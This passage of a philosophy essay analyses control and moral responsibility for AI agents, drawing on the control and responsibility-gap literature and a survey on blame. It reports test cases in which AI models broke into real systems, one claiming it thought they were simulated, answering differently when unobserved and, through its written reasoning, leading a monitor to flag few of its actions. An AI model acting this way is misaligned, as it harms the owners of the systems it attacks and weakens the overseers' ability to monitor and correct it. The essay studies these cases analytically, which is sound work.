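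| Strangers' machines are certain to run the code anyway | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0 |

As things stand, uploading is better than doing nothing. If the target were certain to run the code anyway, doing nothing would be better, so the model intended the target to run it. If strangers were certain to run it anyway, uploading would still be better, so the model did not intend them to run it.

If the model gave no weight to the strangers' interests, the result for them would be the same whether it put the probability that they were real at 5 per cent or 100. Not intending the harm is therefore a weak defence, as it is for a worker who leaves radioactive material in an office to save himself a walk.

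Opus 4.7's attack is harder to classify. If someone had guaranteed it the company's user list, it would have had no reason to break in, so it intended to get the list. The test can't settle whether it intended to get a real company's list without permission, because nothing the model did made the company real or withheld the permission, so there is no further outcome to guarantee. Whoever applies the test has to choose a description of the outcome, and an outsider may choose one that played no part in the model's reasons. We can use the test to identify the results an agent was after, but not to find out whether it knew that in doing one thing it was also doing another.

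### What could count as awareness

Kittle's analysis doesn't specify how to tell whether an agent is aware that doing one thing would be doing another. For a person, we usually rely on what she says, how she acts and what was in front of her, but for Mythos 5 these kinds of evidence conflict.

The model's written reasoning nearly always called the internet a simulation. Its answers varied with the timing and wording of the questions. It admitted possible harm 27 per cent of the time when told that the operators would not read the answer, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into English descriptions. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning referred to a simulation, the tool's description indicated that something was real, though the surrounding text expressed no doubt about the simulation. The tool sometimes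 produces false descriptions, and Anthropic regards the 44 cases as only weak evidence of a hidden doubt.

Behaviour alone doesn't show whether someone didn't know or didn't care. A man who walks past a drowning child may not have seen her, or he may have seen her and not minded. To tell the difference, we need a situation in which someone who doesn't care would still use the information. For example, testers could give the model a task that it can complete only by sorting real systems from simulated ones. If it sorted them correctly in the middle of a long session, it would have the awareness that Kittle's analysis requires, whatever it wrote in its reasoning. Showing the evidence to separate copies was a similar test, but those copies had no attack in progress. The test shows that the information was available to the model, much as the large white letters were to Simon.

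A sceptic may reply that talk of awareness is only a manner of speaking. On a view like Keshet's, the word "simulated" in the model's reasoning means nothing to the model. It is text that makes the model more likely to issue some commands, and the model no more sincerely believed it than a faulty thermometer sincerely believes it is 22°C. The sceptic can still use Beckers's definition and Ward's test as specifications for engineers, with "belief" as a name for a number in a calculation, but can't accept that Mythos 5 was reckless in the same sense as the hunter.

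An agent's written reasoning can affect monitoring even if it expresses no belief. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 session through a monitoring system that reads an agent's reasoning and actions afterwards. The system flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the reasoning's claims about a simulation led it to classify the actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the system flagged about 50 per cent.

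List's approach suggests testing the sceptic's claim by checking whether explanations that mention beliefs do better than explanations that don't. They do fairly well for Opus 4.7. If it believed that the company was real and had given permission, evidence about permission should change its behaviour and evidence about reality should not, and this is what happened. They do less well for Mythos 5. If it attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, strong evidence to the contrary should have made it attack less, but mostly it didn't. Many of the results can be explained more simply, without mentioning beliefs, if the model tends to continue whatever it has been doing unless it is told to stop in the most recent text. This doesn't show that Mythos 5 had no beliefs, since people also carry on with plans they have reason to doubt. But the evidence about whether it knew the systems were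 real is weaker than the evidence about what Opus 4.7 took for granted.

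## The person who starts an AI system

People started the AI agents that attacked strangers' computers during the 2026 tests, and they could have left those agents switched off. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, uses an imaginary car factory to ask what the person who starts a system controls. The factory needs a human only to press a start button. Each time someone does, robots build a car, stopping only when they finish or fail. They normally follow the blueprint, but one day a part is missing. Instead of halting, the robots change the design, make a substitute from other parts, and build a working car that nobody planned.

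On a normal day, whether the factory builds the planned car is up to the person at the button, because pressing the button reliably produces one and leaving it alone produces none. Calderonio holds that person responsible for the car. But Calderonio thinks it may be too much to hold the same person wholly responsible for the altered car, especially if it is faulty or someone gets hurt, because the person could neither foresee nor control the change. Calderonio doesn't blame the robots, since they only ran a program that allowed them to adapt.

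### Does control pass along a chain?

The case has one more link than a householder's light switch. A person controls a system, and the system controls a process. It is tempting to reason as follows:

1. The person at the button controls the robots.
2. The robots control how the car is built.
3. So the person at the button controls how the car is built.

This inference would be valid if control were transitive, like "is taller than". If Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Cath, then Ann is taller than Cath. Control sometimes passes along a chain. In Mele's example, Joe drags a log to a woodpile with a rope. He controls the log by controlling the rope, because where he pulls the rope determines where the log goes. But pressing the start button determines only whether the robots run. What they do about a missing part depends on their program and the other parts within reach.

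A person who starts an AI system may control some of its outcomes but not others. Suppose a passenger enters a destination in a self-driving taxi, and the taxi takes the quickest route. She controls where she ends up, but not which streets she travels along. If the taxi passes her old school, that wasn't up to her, even though she controlled the taxi and the taxi controlled the route. Someone who controls a system controls an outcome of what it does only when the part she controls settles that outcome.

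The gap can be large even when every link is reliable. Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon on 100 patrols, each time with orders to search a region and attack enemy vehicles. It takes off every time, and it hits 99 per cent of the targets it selects. On two patrols, it selects a lorry full of surrendering soldiers. On Shepherd's measure, the commander's control over whether the weapon flies is 1, and the weapon's control over hitting its chosen target is 0.99. But if the commander had wanted it to hit a lorry like that one, sending it on patrol would have worked only about twice in 100 attempts. We can't find his control over the deaths by multiplying 1 by 0.99, because that leaves out how the weapon selects its target.

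### What the commander could have prevented

Calderonio applies the idea of the start button to a commander who activates an autonomous weapon that later kills the wrong person. In Calderonio's view, the commander still meets the control condition for moral responsibility, because he could have chosen not to activate the weapon. He could also foresee that a weapon operating by itself might make mistakes. Pressing the button was the last relevant act of will before the death, and without it the death would not have happened.

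If meeting the control condition means that the death itself was up to the commander, the argument has to go like this:

1. It was up to the commander whether he activated the weapon.
2. If he had not activated it, it would not have killed this person.
3. So it was up to the commander whether it killed this person.

The button that lights red or green at random shows that this argument is invalid. The presser could have prevented the red light by leaving the button alone, but the colour wasn't up to her. The premises show only that the commander could have prevented the death, not that he could have brought it about or chosen who died.

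The car factory is also a counterexample. The person there could have not pressed the button, and then there would have been no altered car, but Calderonio says that this person could not control the alteration. The commander, unlike the person in the factory, has reason to expect mistakes, but on the view that separates control from knowledge, this gives the commander no extra control.

The commander's knowledge matters on Kittle's view, which makes awareness part of ability. He knows that activating the weapon might kill the wrong person and that leaving it off would certainly prevent this. He therefore meets Kittle's two requirements for doing something freely, as the plant worker with the radioactive material did. So Calderonio may be right that the commander had enough control to be responsible, even though it wasn't up to him who died.

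The power to prevent a harm is too common to single out the commander. The mechanic who fuelled the weapon and the engineers who built it could have refused. A bank robber's parents could have prevented the robbery by not having children. Calderonio excludes the parents because children grow independent, while an AI system always needs someone to activate it. Singling out whoever made the last relevant decision would exclude the mechanic, but it could also exclude the commander. Suppose a radio operator sees the weapon turn towards the surrendering soldiers and could recall it, but does nothing. The operator then made the last relevant decision, yet few people would excuse the commander for that reason.

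Much of Calderonio's paper argues that AI systems aren't agents at all. Someone whose alarm clock rings can stay in bed, but the factory, once started, can only carry on. Even if a programmer made the system refuse instructions at random, the refusals would express the programmer's will, not the machine's. Calderonio concludes that this makes it much easier to say who is responsible. But a person can start something that isn't an agent and still lack control over the outcome. Someone who pushes a boulder down a hill, for example, may have very little control over whom it hits.

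### Matthias and Sparrow on the responsibility gap

In 2004 Andreas Matthias described what he called a responsibility gap, which arises when a machine that learns causes harm and, in words that Calderonio quotes, "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. Its makers may be unable to predict what it will do, because its behaviour depends partly on what it has encountered since they released it.

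Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applied the idea to war. In his example, an uncrewed aircraft run by an advanced AI system bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Sparrow stipulates that the system understands the situation and attacks for a reason, not because of a targeting error. The reason might be that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

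Sparrow finds nobody who can fairly be held responsible in the pilot's place. The programmers may have warned the buyers about the system's limits, and the more it learns for itself, the less they can predict or control its choices. The commander's orders influenced what the system did but didn't determine it. The machine can't be held responsible either, because punishment requires something that can suffer. Sparrow also holds that fighting a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

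Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers. A child assassin might kill a particular enemy more reliably than a bomb dropped from a great height, but Sparrow denies that commanders control the children they send, because a child can act independently. The weapon's unpredictability does not fully explain the difficulty, since he accepts that an officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible when a shell lands in the wrong place.

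This idea of control differs from Shepherd's. If the child succeeds more often than the bomb, the officer has more control over the death on Shepherd's measure when he sends the child. Kelley's conditions don't clearly support Sparrow either, because they allow an outside factor to contribute to a success if the controller knowingly uses it as a means, as the officer does with the child.

Sparrow also relies on the principle that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. Contract killing makes this hard to accept. The killer decides whether to take the job, but the client who pays him is also responsible for the death. Sparrow could reply that the client wanted the victim dead, while the commander never wanted anyone to bomb prisoners. That is a good reason to treat them differently, but it depends on what they wanted, not on how autonomous the killer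 was. If the commander had sent the same weapon hoping it would bomb prisoners, he would be in much the same position as the client.

### Himmelreich on control over a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, replies that the commander does have control, but over something more general than the death of these soldiers. In his version of the case, a drone on patrol mistakes surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets. Himmelreich proposes that a person has control over whether an outcome occurs if:

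1. there is an order the person can give such that
2. if the person gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and
3. if the person did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

A commander who orders a reliable drone to bomb a specific compound at a specific time meets this definition, so a person can control an explosion through an AI system. But a commander who orders a drone to patrol a region and engage legitimate targets does not control whether it bombs any particular target, because in similar situations it might have bombed something else, or nothing.

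The definition requires that a suitable order exists, but the commander need not know which one it is. Tom would therefore control his locked door, because some code he can type would open it. Himmelreich deliberately leaves knowledge out because it belongs to a separate condition on responsibility.

He then distinguishes two outcomes of the patrol. In outcome A, the drone bombs these particular soldiers. In outcome B, it bombs some target or none. The commander has no control over A, but he does control B, which Himmelreich treats as a risk of harm. Many people will feel that the commander is responsible for A as well, and this creates a conflict between three claims:

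1. Outcome A was outside the commander's control.
2. Nobody is responsible for something they did not control.
3. The commander bears responsibility for A.

Philosophers have rejected each of these. Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control gives a reason to reject the first, because guidance control doesn't require the power to prevent an outcome. Some reject the second because they accept that luck can affect what someone is responsible for, and others because they trace responsibility back to an earlier act. Himmelreich rejects the third. The commander has to answer for taking a risk, and we can't tell exactly what he is responsible for from our feeling that he is responsible.

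Himmelreich supports this with the example of a killer who operates a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer has no control over whether the first victim dies, but he controls whether one of them does, and he is plainly responsible. The example makes the argument look stronger than it is, because the killer controls whether somebody dies, whereas outcome B includes patrols in which nobody does. B amounts to little more than the drone being in the air with permission to fire. So Himmelreich has shown only that the commander controls whether there is a risk, which is also the most that Calderonio's argument shows.

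That may still be enough for a kind of responsibility. Himmelreich describes a mountain rescue commander who sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the attempt is dangerous. The climber and one ranger die. The commander may have done nothing blameworthy, but the families can fairly ask for an explanation of the decision. A drone commander owes at least as much of an explanation. But Sparrow wanted someone who could justly stand trial for the bombing, and having to explain a risk doesn't make the commander that person unless taking the risk was reckless or negligent.

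### Gaps in control

Looking for someone to blame may be a distraction. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that some harms are nobody's fault, and that when a harm is someone's fault, the blame falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real problem is that a machine may be more dangerous than is morally acceptable, which they call a control gap.

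Suppose a weapon is acceptable only if it attacks surrendering soldiers on no more than one patrol in 10,000. A weapon that does so on two patrols in 100 has a control gap, even if everyone knows whom to blame. One that meets the standard might still kill a prisoner someday, with no control gap and no one at fault.

A later paper, *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024), defines a control gap as a mismatch between the causal control an agent has and the moral control it ought to have or imitate. This definition fits the commander's case better. He can send the drone or keep it on the ground, but someone who decides whether people live or die ought to be able to tell fighters from prisoners and act on the difference. If neither he nor the drone can do this reliably, that is a reason not to send it, whether or not we can settle who would be to blame.

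### Meaningful human control

Engineers need to know how much control is enough, and many have adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" from debates about autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed a theory of it from Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control, with two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons changed. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to have a proper technical and moral understanding of it.

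Tracking doesn't require anyone to be able to intervene. A drone that has lost contact with its base could still spare surrendering soldiers because its designers made it sensitive to signs of surrender. It would satisfy the tracking condition, at least in this respect, even though nobody could now recall it. A system can therefore be under meaningful human control while nothing it does is up to any human.

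Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turn the two conditions into four properties that designers can work towards:

1. People have explicitly defined the situations in which the system should operate, including the moral limits on its use, and it stays within them.
2. The people and the AI system have compatible pictures of the task, the surroundings and each other's abilities.
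3. The relevant people have the ability and the authority to control the system, so that they can act on their responsibility.
4. There are explicit links between what the AI system does and what people do who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The third property applies most directly to the person who starts a system. It includes a rule that nobody's responsibility should exceed their authority, and nobody's authority should exceed their ability. A driver may have the authority to take over from an automated car at any time, but if the car waits until the last second to warn her, she lacks the ability. A manager who signs whatever list of candidates an AI system produces, without examining any of them, has authority over hiring but exercises little control over it. Sparrow had a similar worry about fighter pilots who rely on an AI system to label aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot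 makes the final decision, but it will be wrong if the label is wrong.

By this rule, the commander in Calderonio's example has too little ability to be fully responsible for who dies. But the rule doesn't excuse him. It covers how designers and organisations should assign responsibility, and someone who knowingly launches a weapon he can't direct or recall has broken it himself. Like the drunk driver, he is responsible for putting himself in that position.

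### Overseeing an agent in advance

AI agents take many small steps quickly, which makes it harder for a person's ability to match her responsibility. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) give the example of a research leader whose AI agent handles dozens of emails an hour. She might as well write the emails herself if she has to approve each one, but if she only checks general patterns, she may notice a harm too late. They propose that she do much of the oversight beforehand by writing down the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, what it should weigh and when it must consult her. Afterwards she would read the records and revise her instructions.

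Suppose a person delegates her email to an AI agent, and it sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. Baum and colleagues ask whether her instructions protected the things her role required her to protect, such as confidentiality, and whether she checked the records often enough. They don't ask whether she foresaw or controlled that message, because she gave up that kind of control when she delegated her email. Even if she did everything well, they hold that she owes the people affected an explanation, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. They call this strict moral answerability and distinguish it from blame, which she would deserve only if she could neither justify nor excuse what happened.

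They conclude that their approach closes the responsibility gap and may make several parties fully answerable for one harm, since the company that supplied the agent may also have to answer for it. This is convincing if a responsibility gap means that nobody owes an explanation. If it means that nobody deserves blame or punishment, the gap remains whenever a careful person's careful instructions lead to harm. Their account still shows that someone can have duties towards the victims of an outcome that was not up to her. They discuss one person supervising one or more agents and leave aside shared supervision.

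Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define being in control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that aren't foregone conclusions, and to achieve them reliably. Someone whose goal is to win a fair lottery isn't in control, because she can't win reliably. Nor is someone whose goal is for the sun to rise, because it will rise anyway.

On their account, a person must also be able to change her goals, notice what is happening, decide what to do, intervene, cope with obstacles, and keep the parts of her system working towards compatible goals. A commander who loses radio contact with his drone can no longer do several of these things for that mission. He may still be in control at a higher level if he can reliably keep enemy supplies out of the valley over a month. Similarly, the taxi passenger controls the destination but not the route.

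Chin and colleagues count a goal as a foregone conclusion if a person can reliably achieve it by doing nothing. Taken strictly, their definition implies that a commander who wants his drone to kill no prisoners is not in control of that outcome when he leaves the drone in its hangar, although Calderonio relies on exactly this power. It would also deny that a householder who wants a dark room is in control when he leaves the light switch alone. Kittle's two-way power handles such cases better because it includes the ability to refrain from acting.

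### Whom do people blame when an AI system hacks a bank?

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies of how people in the United Kingdom and the United States judge such chains. In the first, 50 participants read about Henry Brown, who asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". He doesn't mention banks or crime. The system considers various options and hacks into hundreds of bank accounts, causing millions of dollars in losses.

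Participants rated the AI system and its user, Henry, separately on scales from 0 to 100. On average, they rated the system higher than Henry as a cause of the harm (80.4 vs. 42.2), for blame (78.4 vs. 45.0), and for how far each could have foreseen the outcome (67.9 vs. 38.1). They rated the likelihood of the harm at 16.1 without the system and 38.3 without Henry, so they did not fully accept that nothing would have happened if he hadn't made his request. Perhaps they thought another user would have made a similar one.

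The second study, with about 160 participants, varied what the user asked for. In one version, Henry explicitly tells the system to break into the bank. In another, he only asks for money, as before. In the third, he merely mentions that he needs funds for a political campaign, and the system sets out to gain money and influence by itself. These were the mean ratings, with the AI system's first and the user's second:

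| What the user chose | Cause of the harm | Blame | Could foresee it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal and the hacking | 62.2 / 82.0 | 47.4 / 86.7 | 51.9 / 81.0 |
| Only the goal | 79.5 / 50.9 | 73.7 / 49.7 | 68.9 / 42.3 |
| Neither | 78.1 / 48.0 | 73.2 / 49.4 | 69.3 / 41.3 |

Henry could have prevented the hack in either of the first two versions by not making his request, but participants rated him much higher as a cause when he had asked for the hack itself. This fits the idea that control passes along a chain when the user's instruction determines what the system does, though it also fits the simpler idea that people judge a user by his intentions. When the system had chosen the crime, it made no significant difference whether the system or the user had set the goal of making money.

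The third study swapped the roles. When an AI system asked a person to make money and the person decided to hack the bank, participants rated the person above 90 as a cause and the system below 30. An AI system that made the same decision in the second study had scored 79.5. When an AI system told a person to hack the bank and the person obeyed, participants again rated the person higher, at 83.1, compared with 56.6 for the system. People therefore seem to see a person who follows such an order as freer than a machine that does.

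The fourth study added the company that developed the system. In one version, the company's tests had shown that the system could attack banks, but the company released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the company never ran the tests. Participants rated the company as highly causal in both versions. Including the company lowered the user's ratings, especially when he had asked only for money, but left the system's largely unchanged.

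In the fifth study, the AI system had two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants rated the tool at 78.4 as a cause, the language model at 68.7 and the user at 25.0. In the second study, where the system was a single unit, participants rated the user at 50.9. But describing the system as two parts did not reduce his power to prevent the hack. His lower rating suggests that people divide causation among the candidates a story mentions, so the ratings are a poor guide to what was up to him.

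Carro and Lagnado think their results count against the responsibility gap, because people still held users and developers causally responsible. But Matthias and Sparrow were asking whether anyone can justly be held responsible, and a survey of what people think can't settle that. The first study could support a version of their worry, because participants gave most of the blame to the AI system. If Sparrow is right that nobody can punish a machine, the bank's customers would have no suitable target for their anger.

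The story's wording may also have encouraged participants to blame the system, since it said that the system "took the initiative" and made the decision "autonomously". The researchers also acknowledge that they did not ask how much control Henry had.

### What AB 316 leaves open

If the bank's customers sued Henry in California, he couldn't escape liability by claiming that the AI system hacked the bank by itself. The state's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

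A customer must still prove the rest of the case after the defendant loses one defence. As Carro and Lagnado note, liability normally requires that the harm would not have happened without the defendant. Proving this would show only that the defendant could have prevented the harm by leaving the system alone, which is what Calderonio shows about the commander.

The rule also bars the defence for both the Henry who asked for money and the Henry who told the system to break into the bank. Getting the accounts hacked was much more up to the second Henry, who knew what he was asking for and had a system able to do it. Since the rule applies to both in the same way, it doesn't show which of them had the power to settle the outcome. If California repealed it, neither man's power over the AI system would change.

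Lawmakers can have good reasons for such a rule even when the harm was not up to the defendant. Victims need someone who can compensate them, and people who expect to pay for harm have a reason to choose safer systems and supervise them. Some offences are strict, meaning a person can be liable without intention, recklessness or negligence. Baum and colleagues likewise distinguish who must pay from who owes an explanation. A court could order Henry to repay the customers and still accept that he had no idea his request would lead to a crime.
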